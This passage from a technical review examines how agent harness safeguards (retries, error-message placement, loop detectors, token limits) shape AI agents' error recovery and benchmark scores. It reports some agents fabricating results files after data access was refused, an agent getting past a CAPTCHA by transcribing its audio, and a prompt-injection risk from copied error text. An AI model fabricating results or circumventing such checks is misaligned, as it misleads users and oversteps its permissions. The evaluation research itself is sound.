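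*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests how well an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong. The researchers inserted 14 types of error into runs where an agent makes several tool calls in parallel. Some errors, such as time-outs, produce an error message. Others are mistakes in the plan, such as a missing dependency between two steps, and may not produce one. The agent has to find the error and write a new plan. A rubric scores the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the repair.

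Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score. When the error was in the latest round, it solved 94.8% of tasks but scored only 69.2 out of 100 on the rubric: 73.6 for structure, 78.9 for diagnosis and 55.2 for the repair. When errors had spread over several rounds, its average fell slightly, to 66.9. GPT-4o mini solved 89.3% of the easier tasks with a rubric score of 42.0. The models differ much less in success rate than in rubric score because an agent can make unnecessary calls and still reach the right result.

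### Where the error message goes

To find out how much the position of an error message matters, Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using four main forms:

- **C0** is the original conversation, with the error in the tool's result.
- **C1** adds a sentence of guidance to the end of that result.
- **C2** deletes the failed call and its result. A note at the end of the user's request names the call, its arguments and the error, followed by the guidance.
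- **C3** keeps the failed call and its result, and puts the same note and guidance in a new user message after them.

If an agent asks for a flight's status while the service is briefly down, the guidance is "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed". If the service refuses access, the guidance is to tell the user. Because the guidance includes the right action, the tests measure whether a model follows it and don't show whether the model could diagnose the error on its own.

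The first study used 60 invented scenarios. The engine always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling couldn't cause differences between the forms. The table shows how often three of the models took the correct next action, which was to repeat the call after a transient error or stop after an unrecoverable one. It also includes a version of C2 without the guidance.

| Model and error | C0 | C1 | Note without guidance | C2 |
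|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, transient | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, transient | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, transient | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrecoverable | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When transient errors appeared in the tool's result, Qwen3-8B never retried, and adding guidance there barely changed that. Moving the error into the user's message fixed this completely, even without guidance. But without guidance, the move also made the model call the tool again in 40% of cases where it should have stopped.

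This is probably because deleting the failed call makes the request look as if nobody has acted on it, so the model calls the tool again. Retrying helps after a brief outage but hurts after a refusal. With the failed call deleted, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped calling the tool, even when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed call and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

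That result led to C3, which Woo and colleagues tested on new scenarios. After unrecoverable errors, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. The drop with C2 came from deleting the failed exchange. Adding a new user message wasn't enough by itself, because Llama-3.1-8B still never stopped when the failed exchange was missing.

Averaged over all error types, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones. Almost all of this advantage came from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Without them, C3 trailed C2 by 0.1 points in the smaller models and 0.2 in the larger ones, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3 than with C2. C3 is the safer default, mainly because it avoids C2's very poor results in the Llama family.

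The invented conversations were short. In a test with errors inserted into six recorded coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct action in 57.8% of cases with C3, 45.6% with C2 and about 23% with C0. A reply counted as correct if any of its calls was right. Under a stricter count, C3's lead over C2 shrinks to 6.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

C3 also creates a security risk. It copies text from a tool into a user message, which models may treat as more authoritative than tool output, so an attacker who controls the error text could insert instructions. Woo and colleagues noted this risk but did not test it.

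### From the next action to the finished task

An agent can choose the right next action and still fail the task, so Woo and colleagues added C3, with its rule-based error classifier, to their inference engine and ran it on the simplest of ToolMaze's four task levels. Success on announced faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. Nearly all of the smaller models' gain came from transient faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%.

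The scoring favours this kind of guidance because it checks for the actions that correct guidance recommends. The model passes a transient-fault test only if it calls the failed tool at least twice itself, and a permanent-fault test only if it calls no other tool after reaching the broken one. An agent whose harness silently retried the call would fail the transient test even if it completed the task. The gains are therefore better evidence that agents react correctly to faults than that they complete more tasks.

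The engine's rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's announced errors. They gave wrong guidance for 3.9%, always by treating a permanent error as transient, and none for the rest. In a comparison run, the harness was given the exact kind of every fault, and scores rose another 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though the guidance was in the tool's result, the weaker position. Identifying the fault correctly therefore seems to matter more than where the guidance appears. A tool's developer often knows the kind of fault and could state it in the error message, so that nobody has to guess it from the wording.

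C3 had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). Poor classification can't be the main reason, because exact knowledge of the fault didn't help either. There was probably little to gain, since time-outs and renamed parameters lowered recovery by only about four points in Kraishan's own runs. The missing tool did more harm, but the engine treats that error as ambiguous and adds no guidance.

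In a small test with a coding agent, C3 most clearly improved honesty. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with C3. Without C3, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. The two models wrote a results file in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and the contents must have been made up because the models had no data.

### Advice compared with a neutral reminder

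Advice can seem useful merely because it gives the agent another chance. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) controlled for this by comparing advice with a neutral reminder. The agents worked in a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking issues. They had to read some files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and report, so the test measured whether agents carried out the steps correctly.

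The faults included rate limits of one or five seconds, a burst of server errors, a forged verification and a revoked permission. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the harness could give it one more turn, with either a neutral reminder or advice. The reminder read, "Take one more ordinary turn using the existing task and conversation." The advice listed the unfinished steps and ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step was still blocked.

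| Model | Advice won | Reminder won | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 points |

Each model had 216 planned pairs of runs, and most pairs tied. Missing results leave the last two differences uncertain. For GPT-4.1, the difference over all planned pairs could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

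All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved a rate limit. In each one, after receiving the advice, the agent called no tools, although it still had them, and reported that the rate limit had stopped it. Another attempt would very probably have worked. Among runs that hit a rate limit and then received a message, 45 of 47 succeeded with the neutral reminder, compared with 25 of 45 with the advice. The instruction to report an incomplete task seems the most likely cause, but Gupta didn't test it separately from the rest of the message. The nine tasks also came from only three types of incident, so the size of the effect may differ in other work.

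Advice can also harm newer models. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice than without it in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none, all during bursts of server errors.

Gupta later revised the recovery policy and tested it with GPT-4o mini on six new tasks. The agent left GitLab in the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, with one result unknown, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. The new messages contained information as well as advice. For example, if a write succeeded but its reply was lost, the harness could report that the issue already existed and give its number. The success rate hardly changed when Gupta removed the issue numbers, but the messages still contained other facts about what had run.

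On an earlier set of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome using automatic recovery alone, so the revised advice could not raise their completion rate on those cases.

Several differences could explain why guidance did so well on ToolMaze and so poorly in Gupta's main comparison:

| | ToolMaze test | Main GitLab test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
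| Baseline | The tool's original error | A neutral reminder, with automatic waits for rate limits |
| Timing of the advice | Right after the error | When the agent tries to finish too early |
| Tasks | Short chains of simulated tools | A fixed procedure in a real application |
| Success | The right reaction to the fault | Correct files and issues, required reads, verification and a valid final reply |

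The choice of baseline probably matters most when judging whether advice helps agents recover. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents fully succeeded in 44 of 144 runs with no late message or automatic retry, 72 with one automatic retry, 93 with a neutral reminder and 89 with advice. Advice seems to double the success rate when compared only with no message or retry, but it did no better than the neutral reminder.

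The results also depend on how success is defined. In the main comparison, 318 runs left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full test, nearly all because the agent had skipped a required read or verification. A test that checked only the files and issues would have passed them.

### Keeping failed calls in the history

The makers of the agent Manus advise developers to leave failed actions in the context, so that the model has the evidence and stops repeating them. *Feedback That Backfires* found the opposite effect in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper measures how a recorded failure changes the probability of the same call:

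$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $a$ is the failed call, $C$ is the history before it, $o$ is the error message and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the call. If $G$ is positive, recording the failure makes a repeat less likely. $G$ was negative for all six models, at about −1.03 per token, so recording the failure multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$.

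In one test, the models scored four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. For the smallest model it rose from 0.14 to 0.88, and for Llama-3.2-1B from 0.01 to 0.25.

To test whether the models misunderstood the error or were copying text from the history, the paper replaced the error with "Call recorded.", which doesn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. More detailed errors made no measurable difference, while error messages that quoted the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, and a bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well.

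These numbers don't show that deleting a failure is safe. The paper's failed calls were correct calls that had been altered, for example by dropping an argument, and the models would rarely have written them on their own. In a real run, the model repeats a call it chose itself, and deleting the record restores the conditions that led to that choice. This explains why clean restarts made loops more common in the same study.

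The effect also seems to reverse in larger models. A straight line through the six results puts $G$ at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and the paper warns against relying on the figure. Woo and colleagues calculated $G$ for most of their own models and got averages of +0.45 per token for the smaller group and +0.52 for the larger one. On average, a recorded failure cut the probability of each token in the call by more than a third, but in about 12% of cases it made a repeat more likely. These are group averages on a different set of tasks, so they don't show the model size at which the effect reverses.

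For models with about 8 billion parameters or more, the evidence mostly supports the Manus advice to keep failed calls in the context. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call far more often when the record of that call was missing, and Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly only when the failed exchange stayed in place. For models below 2 billion parameters, replacing the failed call with a short description works better.

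### Training for recovery

Developers who can train a model can also teach it to recover. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, started from a weakness in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight attempts fail with the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Even when the rewards differ, a negative score discourages a failed call without showing what to do instead.

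Fission-GRPO turns each failed tool call into a training exercise by adding the call and an error message to the conversation, then sampling a new group of attempts from that point. Some of these usually succeed, so the model learns which responses to the error work. The exercises use the model's own recent failures, so they continue to match its mistakes as it improves. This training may also counteract the copying seen in small models, since an attempt that repeats the failed call earns a low reward.

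The training method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 42.75% to 46.75%. The share of runs that succeeded after at least one failed call rose by 5.7 points. Before the training, that share averaged around 20%, compared with more than 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Another model writes many of the error messages for these exercises. It has access to the correct call but isn't supposed to reveal it. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable message gives the exact value required for a parameter, so the practice messages may be more helpful than many real error messages.

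Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks with injected faults, giving no reward to any attempt with four or more identical calls. Without a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, training still collapsed within 30 rounds, and more than 80% of the model's behaviour became repetitive.

The model also received recovery notes, which contained a map of alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents had recovered from each error. On 402 new retail tasks with faults, the model solved 20.1% without either method, 26.4% with training alone, 36.9% with the notes alone and 40.8% with both. When there were no faults, its score stayed at about 64%.

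The notes helped more than the training, but after each test run, the harness updated the estimates according to whether the benchmark had marked the run as a success. An agent in ordinary use would not have this feedback. The trained model also gained little outside retail without notes for the new area, improving by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL. With those notes, it improved by 9.0 and 5.0 points.

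## How the safeguards change measured capability

A benchmark usually gives each run a single score, often just solved or failed. A safeguard that ends a run, removes text or corrects a mistake can raise or lower that score without any change to the model.

### Scores below what the model can do

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with the same models in several harnesses. In one task, the agent had to move a text box in an image. Moonshot's Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked a quit command, so the shell command hung. In PI, a minimal harness with no default time-out for shell commands, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. In openJiuwen, an agent framework, the shell tool timed out after 300 seconds and reported this to the model. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already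 saved the image, checked it, and passed the task after 11 minutes.

Stopping a run too early can also make a model look less capable than it is. In a task about payment software, Kimi finished its design in OpenHands, then sent the same malformed edit four times. The loop detector ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

PI also ends a run when a reply hits the output limit. openJiuwen instead asks the model to continue. It did this in 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero.

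Lost evidence is harder to notice than a context overflow because the run ends normally with a wrong answer. This often happened with GPT-5.1 when the harness saved the water-chemistry reports to files.

An evaluator can also lower a score by counting faults in the test software as failures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require web searches, files and several steps. A software defect crashed some runs, mostly in the two more elaborate harnesses. The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7.

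| GAIA level | Crashes count as failures | Crashes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easier) | 13 points | 3 points |
| 2 (harder) | 14 points | 28 points |

The same defect exaggerated the simple harness's lead on easy questions and hid half of the elaborate harnesses' lead on hard ones. Excluding crashed runs can also bias the results, because if long runs crash more often, the remaining runs will be the easier ones.

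### Scores above what the model does alone

In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of them, PI and DeepSeek's harness, ended the run there with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent the message "Continue working on the original task". The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version, passed the test and completed the task.

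The message contained no information about the task, so the model already had the skill. But it would not have used the skill without the message, and many users would prefer the agent that asked. The message appeared in 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks on that benchmark, and this was the only task where it changed the outcome compared with both other harnesses.

Other forms of help add an ability, as when a large language model takes over in *Stop Going in Circles*. The resulting scores reflect the work of both models, so reporting them as Jev's alone would be misleading.

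The harness can even account for nearly all of an agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a benchmark one might expect to test error recovery. An agent has to download every page of a simulated trade database, handle temporary errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the remaining rows. Agents using Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with fixed rules and no language model scored 96.8.

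The harness retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models only had to fill in templates. Separately, the scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones, so an invented set of records got the same 0.987 score as the correct set.

The researchers ran seven models on a task with duplicate records to separate the two confounds in the paper's title. They changed who did the work and how the result was scored, and ran each model five times in each harness.

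| | Original scorer | Comparison with the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness does the work | All seven models at 0.987 | All seven at 1.000 |
| Model does the work | From 0.000 to 0.948 | From 0.000 to 1.000 |

Improving only the scorer did not separate the seven models, because they all submitted identical data under the old harness. When only the harness changed, so that the models did the work themselves, their scores differed, but the old scorer gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. With both changes, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

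Those zeros don't necessarily mean that a model can't recover from errors. In a version where the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama collected about 83% of the records. When Llama had to write out the whole cleaned set itself, it submitted nothing useful. The researchers also dropped a task with 750 rows because the rows wouldn't fit into one submission. Without the harness's help, the test can therefore end up measuring how well a model copies out long tables rather than how well it recovers from errors.

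### A test of a model or of a complete agent

Whether a retry or a time-out distorts a score depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues express this as a condition:

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

$D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions the benchmark is claimed to test, and $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set the harness leaves to the model. If the benchmark is claimed to test recovery from network errors but the harness retries every failed request, the condition fails. The evaluator can either give the decision back to the model or report the result as the score of the whole system.

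Whether a limit makes a score wrong depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of a token limit that halts an agent too soon. The score is wrong if the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks. As a measure of one model in one harness with one budget, it is correct, but it may not predict how the model performs with a larger budget.

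A company choosing a customer-service agent should test it with retries and the loop detector on, since its customers will use the agent with them. A researcher comparing how well two models recover from errors should turn off silent retries, or at least count them.

A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure what a capable attacker could do with the model. An attacker can add a time-out, raise a token limit or write a "continue" message, so a harness without these measures may make the model look safer than it is. Help from the harness is less of a concern here if an attacker could supply the same help, but a hint that reveals part of the solution would not meet that condition.

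### Why limits cut off the longest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides the clearest measurements of a limit's effect, reporting how agents' scores change as their token limit increases. One of its measures is the *80% time horizon*. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of solving a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

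This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. If $h$ is the time the task takes a person and $B$ is the number of tokens the agent needs, the relationship is roughly

$$B = c\,h^{\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. At $\beta = 1$, a task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

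Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. A limit of 2.5 million tokens lets it finish a two-hour task but ends every attempt at a four-hour one, even if it could finish with more tokens. A weaker model that couldn't complete the four-hour task under any limit also scores zero. The limit therefore hides the difference between the two models, which is a measure of progress if the better model is also the newer one.

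AISI's trend estimates fit this account. For models released over the past year, the estimated horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit. Growth 60% faster than that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

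Many long tasks must fail for reasons other than the token limit. If tokens were the only obstacle, a limit 20 times as high would make the horizon at least 20 times as long for any $\beta$ up to 1, but it became only about seven times as long. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so extra tokens didn't help. AISI suggests that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

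Long tasks matter most when measuring dangerous capabilities. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million would have reported that no model could carry out the attack, even though the limit was too low for any of them to finish. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, about 8% were solved only at 10 million tokens or more. These tasks have little effect on the average score, but they probably include many of the hardest ones.

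Loop detectors and step caps can have a similar effect even with a generous token limit. Suppose a detector that ends runs has a 1% chance of a false alarm in every 100 calls. It will wrongly end 1% of healthy runs with 100 calls, but

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of healthy runs with 2,000. An evaluator who raises the token limit without checking the detector may gain much less than expected on long tasks. Switching the detector off has a cost as well, because an agent in a loop could then spend the whole 50 million tokens on it.

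### What run logs show about tool errors and time-outs

AISI measured the effect of limits by varying them. For tool faults, most of the evidence comes from logs of failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues collect such findings and state that tool-use errors account for "upwards of 50% of failed tasks" in many evaluations. They list this among the reasons scores understate capability, citing two earlier studies.

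*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for particular problems. Its main results report that the agent met at least one "environmental barrier", such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing code package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

An agent can meet a barrier in a failed run without the barrier having caused the failure. On two of the three benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Runs in which the agent corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Recovery may lead to success, but better models and easier tasks would produce the same pattern.

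The other study, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), introduced a benchmark of long software tasks and sorted agents' failures on it into categories. It defines the tool-use category as "the agent's incorrect use of its available tools". A model that can't use an ordinary file editor has a real weakness, and the score should reflect it. Only some tool errors, such as those from a broken tool or a confusing interface, make a score too low. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much capability the tests miss.

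*SWE-Bench Pro* also has a category for agents that keep reading files and searching for keywords without starting to write a solution. Such runs may end in a time-out. A longer limit would help an agent that is about to start writing, but not one that will go on reading forever, and you can't tell from the final score which kind of agent timed out.

Kirgis and colleagues again cite *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* on time-outs. In their summary table, they state that small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy when time-outs interrupt runs. In the appendix, they say only that small gains may have large effects if interruptions cause most failures. They give no figure for how many failures time-outs cause. They have firmer evidence on token limits from a 2026 study of cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues, in which performance rose steadily each time the token budget was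 multiplied, up to 50 million tokens.

The best evidence on missing tools comes from an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. Its researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default harness lacked. Kirgis and colleagues also cite gains of up to 20% from Epoch AI, a research group, but those came from improving harnesses in general.

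Kirgis and colleagues' own case study shows that different kinds of faults can lower a score. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline version of τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers and has to follow company policy. Nine tasks had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, including a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

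They measured the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Averaged over 13 models, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks. That means agents reliably solved 10 of the 25 sound tasks and only 0.4 of the 25 faulty ones:

$$0.208 \times 50 = 10.4 \qquad 0.400 \times 25 = 10.0$$

The faulty tasks were almost impossible to pass reliably. The researchers had used very low success rates as one sign of a fault, which explains part of this contrast. Most of the faults were in the tasks themselves, so retries or better error messages would not have helped.

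### Comparisons of whole harnesses

Many studies run one model in two harnesses and compare the scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite public leaderboard results for SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the range between the six leading models in SEAL. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so better tools or prompts could explain the gap as easily as any safeguard.

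Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own test of three models on 100 coding tasks, using three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries or context compression. The second added retries, context compression, simpler tool descriptions and clearer errors. The full harness also checked the agent's work at each step, detected repeated actions and could roll back to an earlier state. Scores rose by 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 and by 13 points for GLM-5.1 from the minimal harness to the full one. Within any one harness, the models differed by at most 5 points.

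One study concludes that the harness often matters more than the model. But it tested three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one. A study with more varied models and more similar harnesses should find that the model often matters more.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did find the opposite. They ran five open models in five existing harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores or searching long patient histories. They ran each combination three times, for 8,025 runs in total, and split each average score into parts:

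$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, and $\beta_h$ is the effect of harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ shows whether that harness suits that model especially well or badly, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between repeated runs $\sigma$. The shares of the variance, averaged over four kinds of task, were:

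| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 18% |

The harness mattered most in searches of long patient histories, where it accounted for 40% of the variance, including the interaction. No harness was best for every model.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on the calculation and patient-history tasks, the choice of harness mostly affected how often the agent gave an answer, rather than the quality of its answers. Among questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its answer rates differed by up to 0.54. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks when it used a harness called ZeroClaw. Its low score in that harness is partly due to unfinished runs, so it is weak evidence of whether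 the model can do the calculations.

Li and colleagues tested stronger models and found that the choice of harness can reverse their ranking. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each of two models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek's harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

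Each number comes from one counted run per task, so Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance, but GPT's lead of 19 in PI is too large for that. GPT may have done better in PI because it set its own time-out in 56% to 67% of its shell calls there, so the lack of a default time-out hurt it less.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, found much smaller differences when it compared its own two usual harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop based on the method of the same name. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them.

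To see whether the differences were real, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. For GPT-5, Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex are at a disadvantage because they were designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also checked its own set-up and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them. When it raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. This is compatible with AISI's findings that newer models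 gain more from extra tokens and that the gains depend on the type of task.

METR's result makes a large general advantage for commercial harnesses unlikely, but time-horizon estimates are imprecise, so a modest one could still exist. The result also doesn't rule out a gap of 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. The evidence suggests that once a harness has no serious defects, further refinement often adds little, while a missing time-out or an unsuitable editor can greatly lower a particular model's score.

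### Tests that change one safeguard

To measure what a loop detector or time-out contributes, an experiment has to change that safeguard and keep everything else the same. Comparing scores from two different harnesses doesn't isolate its effect. The table sorts the main results by whether they change only one safeguard.

| Study | What differed | Result | One safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Token limit | Cyber horizon of about 2 hours or 14 | Yes |
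| *DeLoop* | Response to a repeated call | 25.1% solved with no response, 21.7% when the harness ended the run | Yes |
| *CANDID* | Number of repeats before an intervention | Almost no gain over the baseline at two repeats | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Summaries of old history on or off | Scores on browser tasks 0.39 and 0.17 lower without summaries | Yes |
| Lewis | Loop detector, shortened history and command safeguards | More tasks solved in a small context window | No |
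| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Minimal or full harness | 8.5 to 13 points | No |
| Li and colleagues | Whole harness | Up to 27 points for Claude Opus 5 | No |
| METR | Whole harness | No clear difference | No |

Wang and colleagues got their result from a harness they built for the purpose, with two models and a limit of about 65,000 tokens on each prompt. They chose a low limit so that the harness would need summaries, and without summaries Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overflowed it in 67 of 72 browser runs. The existing harnesses, with their normal windows, summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising can't explain much of the difference between them.

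They also changed single features of two existing harnesses. In ZeroClaw, a check on whether the agent has submitted an answer raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51, probably without adding any medical knowledge.

*DeLoop* tests loop detectors most directly, but only with Qwen3-8B. *CANDID* varies the number of repeats that triggers an intervention. With a threshold of two, the agent's accuracy was 33.04%, compared with 32.82% for the baseline. That small gain is for the whole system, which includes other controls such as a check before the agent declares a task finished. The oversensitive detector therefore nearly cancelled the system's benefit, probably by interrupting useful repetition. Moderate changes to the other detector settings made little difference. The test used only three trials per setting, so it can't identify the best threshold.

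None of these studies switches a loop detector on and off for a leading model on coding tasks. Fan and colleagues kept theirs on throughout, and Lewis tested a package. Li and colleagues' logs at least give an upper limit on the harm from OpenHands' detector. It ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeating an edit call without a required argument. Each model attempted 282 tasks across the three benchmarks:

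$$\text{Kimi: } \frac{48}{282} \approx 17\% \qquad \text{other four models: at most } \frac{7}{1128} \approx 0.6\%$$

If every one of those runs would otherwise have earned full marks, the detector lowered Kimi's score by about 17 points on average and the other models' scores by almost nothing. Kimi's actual loss was certainly smaller. Most runs that end before the work is done score zero, so the fact that only one of the 55 runs scored above zero doesn't show that the alarms were right. Without the detector, Kimi might have corrected the call or repeated it until the 500-step limit. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, Kimi avoided the mistake altogether, so a different editor may be the better remedy.

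Researchers can use logs from a harness without a loop detector to estimate how many runs a detector would affect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model, labelled Model F, made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs. A detector that ended a run at the third identical call in a row would have stopped these runs.

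The paper treats repeated input as proof that an agent is stuck in a loop. In its example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a running program three times. If the program was a game with a map, the agent may have walked three steps north.

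## Checking and reporting a safeguard's effect on a score

Whether three identical calls were a loop or three steps north doesn't affect a score unless the harness acted on them. An evaluator can find out how often it did, and what that did to the score, in five steps:

1. Record every truncation, reminder, retry and forced stop.
2. Label how each run ended, separately from whether it passed.
3. Read a sample of trajectories.
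4. Run the same tasks again with one setting changed.
5. Report the score as a range, or as a curve if the setting is a limit.

### Recording events and endings

The harness has to keep this record itself, because a silent retry never appears in the messages that make up a trajectory.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Truncation, elision or offloading | Original size, size kept, and the full text |
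| Reminder or blocked call | The rule, the count it had reached, and the message to the model |
| Retry | Every attempt, with its error and waiting time |
| Forced stop | The limit and its value, plus a saved copy of the history and files |

The saved copy lets the evaluator resume the run later.

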